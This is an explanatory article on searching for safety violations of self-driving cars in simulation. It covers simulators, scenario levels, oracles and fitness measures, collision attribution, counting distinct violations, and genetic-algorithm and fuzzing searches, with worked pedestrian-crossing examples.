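# Searching for safety violations of self-driving cars in simulation with nested optimisation

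## Testing a self-driving car in simulated scenarios

Simulation-based testing of self-driving cars means running a car's driving software in a virtual world and checking whether it drives safely there. The software under test, called the driving system, controls one simulated car, called the ego vehicle. Developers test this way because dangerous situations are expensive and risky to stage with real cars, and because a simulator can replay one situation with many small changes. Nobody can run every variation, so researchers use search algorithms to look for those in which the driving system causes a collision or breaks another safety requirement. Some use nested optimisation, in which each step of an outer search runs an inner search, for example to check whether a collision still happens when the surrounding cars move a little differently.

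### The simulation loop

A test starts from a scenario, which describes the road, the weather, the ego vehicle's route and the behaviour of the other road users. The simulator builds a virtual world from this description and then advances time in small steps. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe each step in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The simulator computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register, such as a camera image or the distance measurements of a lidar (a laser scanner). The driving system takes in this data and returns a driving command that sets the throttle or brake and the steering angle. The simulator applies the command to the ego vehicle, moves everything else in the scene, and produces the sensor data for the next step.

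In their experiments, each step covers 0.05 seconds, so one simulated second takes twenty rounds of this exchange. The run ends when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or a time limit expires. An oracle, the rule that separates a pass from a failure, then checks the recorded run for violations.

Engineers call this loop closed because the driving system's commands change what its sensors register later. If the car brakes late, it is closer to the obstacle in the next image, and the driving system has to respond from there. In an open-loop test, the software only predicts what to do in a recorded drive, and its predictions do not change the recording. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that good open-loop predictions do not necessarily lead to robust driving in a closed loop. A search for collisions needs a closed loop because the driving system cannot hit anything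 in a recording.

The other road users may react too. In CARLA, a widely used simulator, a built-in module controls the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians at every step. The scenario therefore sets the starting conditions and the triggers, and the rest of the run depends on how the driving system and the other road users interact. Even with the same driving system, repeating a scenario in CARLA often produces a different run.

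### Driving systems and simulators

Much of the research uses open-source driving systems. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, whose development the Japanese company TIER IV leads, are complete software stacks with separate modules for detecting obstacles, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. Apollo 12.0 is due on 14 December 2026, according to 第一财经's *Apollo开放平台新版本发布会即将召开 最新开放式自动驾驶架构将全球首发* (2026). Autoware 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026 and adds an option in which an AI model proposes candidate paths, alongside the older rule-based planning, according to 日本時事新聞's *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (2026). Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a roadmap for the next version, so it is unclear how much of the new design already runs. Autoware Mini, a smaller related system, drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu. Sorokin,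 Dinler and colleagues (2026) used Autoware Mini for their search experiments in *SimFusion*.

TransFuser++, by contrast, is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that maps a front camera image, lidar data and the car's speed directly to steering, throttle and brake. Nguyen and colleagues relabelled it TransFuser v5 and trained a successor, v6, which reaches a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. This is 8 points above the previous best. The driving score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) continued this line of work with a camera-only model that trains in less than a day on a single eight-GPU machine. KE:SAI tested the model on six benchmarks and released it with the full training recipe. The older TransFuser++ is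 still relevant to research on testing because Osikowicz and colleagues ran their CARLA experiments on it.

Simulators differ mainly in how much of the physical world they compute. Sorokin and colleagues count CARLA and BeamNG.tech as high-fidelity simulators because they render realistic images, generate lidar data and model the physics of the vehicle in detail. Low-fidelity simulators such as MetaDrive and CommonRoad typically give the driving system the true positions of obstacles instead of raw sensor data, and approximate the car's motion with a simple geometric model. In the SimFusion experiments, low-fidelity tests ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as their high-fidelity counterparts, and sometimes produced the opposite result on whether a scenario was safe.

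CARLA has two release lines, built on different versions of Unreal Engine, the game engine that does its rendering. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5, and the developers expected the older line, on version 4.26, to coexist with it for the foreseeable future. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced an update to the older line in September 2025. Research tends to lag behind the releases, and both Osikowicz and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues used version 0.9.15. In November 2026, TIER IV (2026) announced that it had contributed native Autoware support to CARLA 1.0. Autoware's *CARLA simulator* page lists several of the community projects that users previously had to rely on to connect the two.

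MetaDrive is open source and actively maintained, and it can generate road networks and traffic automatically from a random seed. BeamNG.tech, known for its soft-body physics, was one of the four simulators in the SimFusion study of November 2026. LG suspended active development of its SVL simulator as of 1 January 2022, with no further releases or bug fixes planned. SVL also depends on a cloud service for its maps and vehicles, which anyone reproducing an older SVL experiment has to deal with first. A community project, *SORA SVL*, set out to build a local replacement for the service so that researchers could keep using the simulator.

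Moving an experiment to another simulator is seldom practical. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation, because the two simulators differ in sensor models, data formats and interfaces, so they tested a different driving system there. A published result is therefore specific to the versions of the driving system and simulator used.

### Three levels of scenario

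The word "scenario" can mean anything from a one-sentence description to a complete list of numbers. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel and colleagues (2018) proposed three levels of detail, which most later literature adopted. A pedestrian crossing can illustrate all three.

An abstract scenario describes the situation in words or categories, without numbers, such as a car driving along a straight road when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. Menzel and colleagues called this level "functional" and intended it for discussion among human experts. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) reserves "abstract" for a machine-readable version of the same description. The difference matters little here, since neither form contains numbers.

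A logical scenario consists of parameters and a range for each. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) sets up the pedestrian crossing in CARLA with three parameters: the speed of the ego vehicle (1 to 22 metres per second), the walking speed of the pedestrian (0.5 to 3 metres per second), and how far away the vehicle is when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 metres).

A concrete scenario assigns one value to every parameter, for instance a car at 14 metres per second, a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second and a distance of 25 metres. A simulator can run a scenario only at this level of detail. Geometrically, a concrete scenario is a single point in the region that a logical scenario describes. The scenario space is the set of all points that a search may generate.

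*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios at the level of attributes from concrete scenarios at the level of trajectories, because writers often confuse the two. The pedestrian scenario above is of the first kind. It specifies a speed, a walking pace and a distance, but not the ego vehicle's position at each moment, which cannot be known before the test because it depends on the driving system.

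### A pedestrian steps out

The crossing becomes simple enough for pencil and paper if the pedestrian stands in the path of the car at once, so that walking speed drops out. Let the pedestrian appear *d* metres ahead of a car that travels at speed *v*. The car reacts after a time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. During the reaction time it covers *vt* metres at full speed. Braking from speed *v* to a standstill takes another *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The gap that remains between the stopped car and the pedestrian is

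*g* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*).

A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, covers 7 metres before it starts to brake and 14 metres while braking, so it needs 21 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, the car stops with 4 metres to spare. If the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, the formula gives a gap of minus 1 metre, which means the car hits the pedestrian, at a speed of about 3.7 metres per second.

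The boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios lies where *g* is zero, which means that *d* equals *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). The boundary is curved, so doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second more than triples the distance the car needs, from about 12 metres to almost 39. Near the boundary, the simulator's time steps can also affect the result. At 14 metres per second the car moves 0.7 metres in each step of 0.05 seconds, so a driving system that starts to brake one step later needs 21.7 metres instead of 21, and collides in a scenario it would otherwise have passed with half a metre to spare.

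Nobody has a formula for the gap when the driving system is real. The tester chooses *v* and *d*, but the reaction time results from the whole chain of sensing, detection and planning. It may depend on the light, on a parked van that hides the pedestrian, or on a second car that the software is also tracking. The braking may be hesitant or come in two stages. The tester can learn the gap for a given speed and distance only by running the simulation and measuring it.

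### Why nobody can try everything

In the SimFusion experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, a run in a high-fidelity simulator took from tens of seconds to several minutes. Suppose a run takes one minute and a tester wants to cover the three OpenSBT ranges in steps of 0.1 metres per second for both speeds and half a metre for the distance. That makes 211 car speeds, 26 walking speeds and 121 distances, or 663,806 concrete scenarios, which would take one simulator about 461 days to run. In the SimFusion study, each search for the pedestrian scenario had three hours, enough for 180 one-minute runs.

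More computers help up to a point. OpenSBT can spread its runs over several CARLA servers, and a hundred of them would finish the same grid in under five days. But this scenario is among the smallest. The highway scenario in the SimFusion study has 11 parameters, including the number of other vehicles (two to four) and the number of lanes (two to five). With ten values for each of the other nine, the grid has 12 billion points. At a minute per run, covering it would take one simulator about 23,000 years and a hundred simulators more than two centuries.

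The obvious way to run fewer simulations is to use a coarser grid, but a coarser grid can miss dangerous scenarios. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. In the pedestrian example, with the car at 14 metres per second and steps of 5 metres, the tester sees a collision at 20 metres and a pass at 25, and learns only that the boundary lies somewhere between them, which may be precise enough. But suppose the driving system also has a fault that makes it lose track of pedestrians who appear between 31 and 34 metres ahead. The runs at 30 and 35 metres would both pass, so the tester would not find the fault.

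Benchmarks have the same weakness. Bench2Drive tests a driving system on 220 routes that its designers chose beforehand. A score of 95 is an average over those routes and does not measure how the system drives in situations that fall between them.

Random trials work well enough when unsafe scenarios are common, as they are in the simplified example. With the reaction time and braking rate above, about 30 percent of all combinations of speed and distance in the OpenSBT ranges end in a collision, so a handful of random runs would almost certainly include a collision. A driving system that is close to ready for the road should fail far less often, and its failures may depend on several parameters at once. Testers must then find the unsafe part of a large scenario space without knowing its location or size beforehand, and each trial takes seconds to minutes.

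## What counts as a safety violation, and when two are the same

A search for unsafe scenarios needs a definition of "unsafe" precise enough for a computer to apply to a recorded run. It also needs a way to tell which of two accident-free runs came closer to an accident. Once the search has produced a few hundred collisions, someone has to decide how many different problems they represent. Researchers make these choices differently, and the choices strongly affect how many violations they report.

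### Oracles and fitness functions

The simplest oracle fails a run if the ego vehicle hits something. Most researchers add other requirements. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2026) also fails a run if the ego vehicle crosses a solid lane marking, drives through a red light, or stands still for more than 15 seconds when it could drive on. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) checks for collisions, cars that stop and never move again, and failed missions, such as an emergency stop that the car does not carry out. LEADE, a two-layer search method, distinguishes ten types of violation.

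*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) presents a search tool of the same name that tests Apollo with five oracles based on the grading rules of Apollo's developers. A run fails if the ego vehicle collides, exceeds the speed limit by more than 8 kilometres per hour, spends more than 5 seconds on the line between two lanes, or accelerates or brakes at more than 4 metres per second squared. The limits on acceleration and braking are for comfort, since jerky driving can make passengers sick, and they can conflict with safety. For example, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops 4 metres short of a pedestrian passes the collision oracle but fails the one for hard braking.

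A pass or fail verdict alone gives a search little guidance. In the pedestrian example, the car travels at 14 metres per second and needs 21 metres to stop. It passes whether the pedestrian appears 60, 40 or 25 metres ahead, so a search that uses only verdicts has no basis for choosing 25 over 60 and might as well pick scenarios at random. A fitness function can distinguish these runs. If it returns the gap that remains when the car has stopped, they score 39, 19 and 4 metres, and a search that minimises the gap will move towards the boundary at 21 metres. Liang and colleagues likewise argue against relying on collisions alone, because most runs end without one but many contain near misses that can guide the search.

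A run fails only if the oracle detects a violation, however alarming its fitness score. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) stress in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that observing a violation is very different from inferring a risk from an indirect measure.

### Distance, time and robustness

The minimum distance is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another road user during the run. In one of scenoRITA's scenarios, the display showed 14.9 metres between the centres of two vehicles, but the front of the ego vehicle was only 7.07 metres from the rear of the other. Huai and colleagues therefore measure between the closest points of the two outlines.

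Minimum distance cannot rank collisions by severity. If the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, the car stops 4 metres away, so the minimum distance is 4 metres. If the pedestrian appears at 20 metres, the car hits them at about 3.7 metres per second, and at 14 metres it hits them at about 9.9 metres per second, but the minimum distance is zero in both cases.

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to work by Hayward in 1972. For a car heading straight for a stationary pedestrian, it is the distance between them divided by the car's speed. If the car starts 25 metres away at 14 metres per second, the time to collision is initially 25/14, or about 1.8 seconds. It has fallen to 18/14,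 or about 1.3 seconds, when the car begins to brake 18 metres from the pedestrian.

When the braking car has slowed to speed *u*, the remaining distance is *g* + *u*²/(2*a*), where *g* is the final gap and *a* the braking rate. Dividing by *u* gives a time to collision of *g*/*u* + *u*/(2*a*), which is smallest when *u* equals √(2*ag*). Here the minimum is about 1.07 seconds, reached at about 7.5 metres per second with 8 metres to go. The value rises again as the car slows further, and is undefined once the car has stopped, because the gap is no longer closing. In the 20-metre run, the time to collision falls to zero at impact.

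The third common measure, robustness, is computed from a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A run's robustness value is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and the size of the value shows by how much. For "the car always stays at least 2 metres from the pedestrian", the value is the smallest distance during the run, in metres, minus 2. The 25-metre run scores plus 2, and any collision scores minus 2. If the requirement said "eventually" instead of "always", the value would use the largest distance.

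If "and" joins two requirements, their combined value is the smaller of the two values. Suppose the car must also stay below 15 metres per second. At 14 it has 1 metre per second to spare, while the other requirement has 2 metres to spare. The combined value is therefore 1, and the speed requirement appears more urgent, even though the two values are in different units. Testers have to rescale such quantities before they can compare them, and the choice of scale influences the direction of the search.

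### A small distance at walking speed

All these measures can be misleading. Suppose a car drives through a car park at 1.5 metres per second, about walking speed. A pedestrian crosses in front of it and leaves its path when the car is 1 metre away. Another car drives along a street at 14 metres per second. A pedestrian crosses in front of it and leaves its path when the car is 14.5 metres away. Neither car brakes. The table shows the most critical value of four measures while the pedestrian is in the car's path.

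| Measure | Car park | Street | Run that looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1 m | 14.5 m | Car park |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.67 s | 1.04 s | Car park |
| Distance minus braking distance | 0.84 m | 0.5 m | Street |
| Braking rate needed to stop in time | 1.1 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | Street |

The street run is the dangerous one. If the pedestrian had tripped at the last moment and the driving system had taken its usual half second to react, the car in the car park would have stopped about 9 centimetres short, while the car on the street would have hit the pedestrian at about 9.5 metres per second. A search guided by minimum distance would still concentrate on the car park.

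In *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019) explain that the safe distance depends on speed, so a small distance may be safe when the car is slow. They propose subtracting the safe distance from the actual distance at every moment and keeping the smallest result. The third row of the table does this with the braking distance as the safe distance. The result is also the robustness value of the requirement "always keep the safe distance", so its sign can serve as an oracle. Hauer and colleagues add that the driving system counts as safe if the result is not negative even in the worst scenario. This is correct only if the search has found the worst scenario, and Li and colleagues note that heuristic searches cannot guarantee that.

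*AuthSim* (2025) lists the measure in the fourth row and time to collision among the established search objectives. Both have gaps. Liang and colleagues reject time to collision as a general guide because it becomes undefined or unstable when road users approach from the side or stop approaching, which is common with pedestrians, cyclists and merging traffic.

Reducing a run to a single number also loses information. *SimADFuzz* (2024) gives the example of a car that has to brake twice, first with 5 metres to spare and then with 7. The minimum distance reflects only the first near miss. Kim and colleagues use the average distance over the run instead, but one brief near miss may barely change the average of a long, uneventful drive. Some tools combine several measures. *PAFOT* (2024) adds minimum distance, minimum time to collision and two other measures into one score, so the ranking of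 scenarios depends on the weight given to each measure.

### Collisions that are someone else's fault

An oracle that counts every collision as a violation also fails an ego vehicle that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Such collisions are common in some simulations. *AETHER* (2026) examined 200 vehicle collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault, in tests where the surrounding cars replayed recorded movements and could not react. In 98 percent of them, another car hit the ego vehicle from behind. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the preceding two seconds in only 6 percent, so abrupt braking rarely explains them. When the surrounding traffic could react, the rate of these collisions fell for all four driving models tested, while the rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault showed no clear change. Most of the rear-end collisions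 were therefore probably artefacts of the replay.

In other collisions another road user breaks the law. Huai and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer, an earlier search tool, for 12 hours and found 190 collisions. Another car hit the ego vehicle from behind in 69 of them and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121. Huai and colleagues concluded that none revealed a fault in Apollo. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of a different set of AV-Fuzzer collisions, which attributed 151 of 192 to other vehicles. The corresponding figure they cite for another tool, DriveFuzz, is 10 of 31. A raw collision count can therefore depend more on how aggressively the simulated traffic drives than on the driving system.

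One remedy is to exclude illegal or reckless behaviour by other road users. The oracle that Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021) first described in *SCENORITA* counted every contact between the ego vehicle and another road user as a violation. The 2023 version does not count a collision if another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, or if the other vehicle is on a lane boundary, which Huai and colleagues treat as a sign that it is changing lanes. The fitness function still rewards any road user that comes close to the ego vehicle, so the search can use part of its simulation budget on collisions that the oracle does not count.

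Exclusions can hide faults in the self-driving car, because real people break traffic rules and a good driver can often still avoid a collision. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light 40 metres ahead is breaking the law, but a car that needs 21 metres to stop should not hit them. The lane-boundary rule can hide a similar fault. If a car ahead drifts slowly across the line in full view and the ego vehicle drives into it without braking, scenoRITA's collision oracle records a pass.

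A second remedy is to assign responsibility by fixed rules. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the driving benchmark nuPlan and uses the geometry of the contact to assign fault. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It is not at fault if it is standing still, or if another vehicle hits it from behind, unless it was changing lanes. These rules are quick to apply, but they ignore how the situation arose. When Huai and colleagues reran the tool AutoFuzz, they found collisions in which the ego vehicle had stopped inside a junction to give way and the other car, which could not react, drove into it. They classed these as valid collisions, but under the geometric rules the ego vehicle is not at fault because it was standing still.

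The third remedy is to ask whether the collision was avoidable. In the pedestrian example, braking alone takes 14 metres, so no car at that speed with those brakes can stop in time if the pedestrian appears closer than that. Between 14 and 21 metres, the answer depends on the reaction time, so anyone who calls a collision avoidable has to specify how quickly they expect a driver to react. At 20 metres, for example, a car that reacts in 0.4 seconds stops in time and one that takes 0.5 seconds does not.

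UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to a "careful and competent" driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues turn this idea into a test in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They take a scenario in which the driving system collided, keep the other vehicle's movements fixed, and replace the driving system with a model of a reference driver. They attribute the collision to the driving system if the reference driver avoids it.

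The CARS researchers applied three reference models to the collisions their search method found. A model from the UN regulation avoided 88.7 percent of the collisions, a Japanese model 79.7 percent, and a model based on formal safe-distance rules 97.1 percent. All three avoided 73.8 percent, and only 2.2 percent were avoided by none. The results differed more between search methods than between models. The UN model avoided only 7.3 percent of the collisions produced by one earlier method and 44.8 percent of those produced by another.

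The reference drivers of Xiao and colleagues can only brake, so a collision that a driver could have prevented by swerving may count as unavoidable. This is a particular weakness at roundabouts, where the share of collisions that the UN model avoided fell to 57.5 percent. The study also includes no pedestrians. The result also depends on when the reference driver takes over. A driver who had already slowed to 10 metres per second beside a row of parked vans would need only about 12 metres to stop and could avoid a collision at 13 metres, but a driver who took over when the car was already going too fast could not.

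Avoidability is still the criterion closest to what developers want to know, which is whether a better driving system would have prevented the collision. Checking it requires extra simulations, and some nested searches include the check in the search itself. Liang and colleagues make no such distinctions and count any collision between the ego vehicle and another vehicle as a violation, so their violation rates are not comparable with those of Huai and colleagues.

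### Counting distinct violations

In the pedestrian example, collisions at 20 metres and 20.1 metres are different concrete scenarios, but both happen because the car brakes too late. If the driving system also has the fault imagined earlier and loses track of pedestrians who appear between 31 and 34 metres ahead, a search might report thousands of collisions, but a developer would have only two problems to fix.

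Even a single run can inflate the count, because after a first impact the ego vehicle may keep pushing against the same obstacle and register repeated collisions. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counts only the first of these. Huai and colleagues ignore everything after the first collision in a run, because Apollo's built-in simulation does not model impact physics and the car may drive on through the obstacle.

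Someone has to diagnose the causes of violations before they can be counted. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 test cases on Apollo and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. They grouped these by failed oracle, vehicle states and Apollo's internal messages, which left 156 distinct cases. Further manual analysis reduced these to 15 root causes. In one, Apollo did not plan a lane change because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart, above its limit of 3.8, so the car never reached its destination. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 problems and the corresponding failures disappeared, which is good evidence that they had found the real causes.

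This kind of diagnosis takes expert time and access to the driving system's internals. It works for Apollo, whose separate modules produce readable error messages, but an end-to-end neural network produces much less that an expert can interpret.

scenoRITA automates the job by clustering. For each collision it records six features: the ego vehicle's position and speed, the side on which the impact occurred, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. An algorithm called DBSCAN then groups collisions whose features lie close together, and each group counts as one unique violation. The other violation types use similar features, such as how long the violation lasted. Adding up the results that Huai and colleagues report for each search gives these totals:

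| Violation | Before removing duplicates | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 122 | 62 |
| Speeding | 1,088 | 208 |
| Unsafe lane change | 2,672 | 565 |
| Fast acceleration | 221 | 71 |
| Hard braking | 1,514 | 240 |
| Total | 5,617 | 1,146 |

The total of 1,146 unique violations includes 62 collisions and 311 violations of comfort limits. It combines the results of 20 searches, five repetitions on each of four maps. Huai and colleagues removed duplicates only within each search, so a violation found in all five repetitions on one map could be counted five times.

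Three of the researchers checked the clusters from 10 of their 30 experiments by hand and found that the grouped violations were similar. But similar violations can have different causes. If a pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead of the car in the example, the car hits them at 14 metres per second, before it has time to react. If the pedestrian appears at 33 metres and the car loses track of them, it also hits them at 14 metres per second. If the crossing and pedestrian are also the same, all six features match and the two collisions form one cluster, although only the second reveals the tracking fault. Conversely, clustering may separate the collisions at 14 and 20 metres because their impact speeds differ, although the car braked too late in both.

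The number of unique violations also depends on the choice of features. The 2021 version of scenoRITA used eight features for collisions, including each road user's heading, and Almanee and colleagues reported 1,026 unique violations. The count rose to 1,146 in 2023, but the collision oracle, features, maps and version of Apollo had all changed, so the rise does not show that the tool had improved.

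Other methods compare scenarios instead of outcomes. According to Huai and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer identifies duplicates by the distance between the paths of the other vehicles. Liang and colleagues measure diversity by the average distance between the starting conditions of all violating scenarios. Neither distance shows whether two violations have the same cause. For example, a scenario with a car at 5 metres per second and a pedestrian 4 metres ahead is far, in the scenario space, from one with a car at 22 metres per second and a pedestrian 45 metres ahead. Yet with the half-second reaction time, both end in a collision because the car needs slightly more room to stop than it has.

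## How a search generates unsafe scenarios

A search repeatedly picks a concrete scenario, simulates it and scores the run. The methods differ mainly in how they use earlier results to pick the next scenario. Random sampling, the baseline for all the others, does not use earlier results.

### Random sampling

A tester who samples at random draws a value for every parameter from its range, runs the scenario and applies the oracle. If a share *p* of the scenario space is unsafe, *n* runs produce *np* violations on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the pedestrian example with the OpenSBT ranges, *p* is about 0.3, so ten runs have a 97 percent chance of including a collision. If *p* were 0.001, the 180 one-minute runs that fit into three hours would have only a 16 percent chance of including a violation. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take almost 3,000 runs,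 or 50 hours.

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) used sampled runs to map the hazardous parts of a scenario space. When the space had four parameters and few hazardous points, random sampling found almost none of those points. The map built from random samples scored 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a map built from guided samples was clearly better.

Random sampling needs no fitness function, all its runs can take place in parallel, and the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of *p*. A guided search cannot supply that estimate, because it concentrates its runs where failures seem more likely.

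### The steps of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm works on a set of scenarios, the population, and replaces part of it in each round, or generation.

The tester first encodes a scenario as a list of numbers. The pedestrian scenario becomes the pair (*v*, *d*), while traffic with several moving cars needs a longer list. *PAFOT*, for example, places the ego vehicle in the middle of a grid of nine squares. Each surrounding car follows a sequence of instructions, each with a target square and a speed. If the target square does not adjoin the car's current one, the tool substitutes a square that does.

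The algorithm draws the initial population at random, simulates every member and computes its fitness. It then selects parents, commonly by tournament, which picks two scenarios at random and keeps the better one. Many tools also copy the best scenarios unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism. PAFOT copies the top 25 percent.

Crossover combines two parents by exchanging parts of their lists. In PAFOT, it swaps a car from one scenario, with all its instructions, for a car from the other. Mutation then changes a value at random, for example by replacing one instruction. PAFOT applies each operation with a probability of 0.5. The algorithm simulates the new scenarios and repeats the cycle until it reaches a target or uses up its simulation budget. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a typical search has a population of 20 and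 ten parameters, and lasts six hours.

### Two generations by hand

The car's speed ranges from 1 to 22 metres per second and the pedestrian's distance from 30 to 60 metres. The reaction time is still 0.5 seconds and the braking rate 7 metres per second squared. About 5.6 percent of these scenarios end in a collision, and in all of those the car is travelling fast. The algorithm tries to minimise the fitness, which is the final gap *g* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*). The table shows an initial population of four scenarios, followed by two new scenarios in each of two generations.

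| Scenario | Origin | *v* (m/s) | *d* (m) | *g* (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initial sample | 8 | 36 | 27.4 |
| B | Initial sample | 18 | 54 | 21.9 |
| C | Initial sample | 13 | 40 | 21.4 |
| D | Initial sample | 5 | 57 | 52.7 |
| E | Generation 1: speed of B, distance of C, then speed + 1 | 19 | 40 | 4.7 |
| F | Generation 1: speed of C, distance of B, then distance − 6 | 13 | 48 | 29.4 |
| G | Generation 2: copy of E, then speed + 2 | 21 | 40 | −2.0 |
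| H | Generation 2: copy of C, then distance − 4 | 13 | 36 | 17.4 |

B and C have the smallest gaps in the initial sample, so they become the parents. Crossover swaps their distances, giving one child B's high speed and C's short distance. That combination alone would reduce the gap to 7.9 metres, and mutation reduces it further to 4.7. The other child gets C's lower speed and B's longer distance, so its gap is larger than either parent's.

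The best two scenarios are now E and C. Both have a distance of 40 metres, so exchanging distances changes nothing, and only mutation can produce a new scenario. Raising E's speed to 21 metres per second gives the first collision, at about 5.3 metres per second.

The search needed eight simulations, and eight random runs would have had a 37 percent chance of including a collision. But a real search draws its mutations at random, so it could easily take several more generations than this example, which uses conveniently favourable ones.

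### What PAFOT found

*PAFOT* tested its genetic algorithm in 2024 on Traffic Manager, the module that drives the background cars in CARLA. The ego vehicle shared a four- to six-lane road with two other cars, and each simulation lasted at most 60 seconds. Each method ran ten searches of 100 generations. Of the 4,945 scenarios the genetic algorithm generated, 3,981 (81 percent) ended in a collision, compared with 2,438 of 4,327 (56 percent) for the earlier tool AV-Fuzzer and 997 of 4,000 (25 percent) for random driving manoeuvres. The genetic algorithm finished in 38.7 hours, compared with 60.5 hours for the random baseline, partly because a collision ends a simulation early.

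The grid probably accounts for part of this lead, because it keeps the other cars close to the ego vehicle. The random baseline changed those cars' driving behaviour at intervals, apparently without the grid. Testing random instructions on the same grid would have shown how much of the lead came from the grid and how much from the search.

The count also includes near-copies. *PAFOT* paused its main search 185 times to mutate a promising scenario more heavily, which produces many variants of one situation. It restarts from random scenarios when the fitness stops improving, but it does not remove duplicates or determine who caused a collision. The 81 percent therefore shows that the tool is good at making cars collide, but gives much less information about how many faults it can find.

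### Several objectives at once

To combine several objectives into a single fitness score, the tester must decide beforehand how much each one counts. Developers may want scenarios with a small gap, but also ones with a slow car, because a collision at low speed is harder to excuse. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2000 that is still a standard choice, handles such objectives without weights.

The search sorts scenarios into fronts using Pareto dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the table above, H dominates C because both have a speed of 13 metres per second and H has the smaller gap. H also dominates B and F. No scenario dominates G, E, H, A or D, since each has a lower speed than any scenario with a smaller gap. These five form the first Pareto front. C forms the second front, because only members of the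 first front dominate it, and B and F form the third.

NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front. If there is room for only four of the five scenarios on the first front, it drops the one with the smallest crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm takes the difference between a scenario's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the objective's range on that front. The crowding distance is the sum of these results. The scenarios at the two ends, here D and G, are given an infinite distance, so they always stay. E has a distance of about 0.9, and H and A have about 1.1 each, so NSGA-II drops E.

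This selection is more varied than a ranking by gap alone, but not obviously more useful. The algorithm dropped a near miss with a gap of 4.7 metres and kept D, in which a car at 5 metres per second stops 52.7 metres short of the pedestrian. Crowding distance also compares only the scenarios' scores, so it treats two runs with the same gap and speed as neighbours even if the driving system failed for different reasons.

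Some testers therefore make variety a separate objective. Liang and colleagues reimplemented the testing tool MOSAT with NSGA-II and two objectives. The first is whether a scenario causes a violation, and the second is its average distance from the other scenarios in its generation.

Evidence from outside driving suggests that Pareto selection is more useful when the objectives conflict. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input disturbances that reduce a system's performance while changing the input as little as possible. In one setting with a broad Pareto front, its search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it recovered the best trade-offs, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search guided by a single score and 0.510 for random search. If the objectives barely conflict, there are few trade-offs to recover and a single score may do as well.

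### Fuzzing from well-chosen starting points

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a fuzzer alters existing inputs, called seeds, until a program fails. A feedback-guided fuzzer concentrates on the altered inputs that scored best. In research on driving systems, fuzzing is not clearly separated from genetic algorithms, and many tools are described as both. Fuzzing puts more emphasis on the seeds, which can contain knowledge that a random initial sample lacks.

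Kim and colleagues took this knowledge from the code of Apollo 7.0. They identified 80 possible transitions between the driving situations that its planner distinguishes, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light, and could test 30 of them. Combining these with the possible behaviours of one other car gave 712 seeds. The fuzzer makes several copies of a seed, mutates the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed in each, and keeps the scenarios with the best fitness.

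Kim and colleagues then compared four methods for nine hours each in the SORA-SVL simulator. The complete tool found ten distinct bugs, and purely random inputs found four. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the prepared seeds reduced the tool's count to seven. In this experiment, using knowledge of the planner's code to prepare seeds helped as much as using the genetic algorithm to guide the search. They report only one count per method, so a difference of three bugs could partly be luck.

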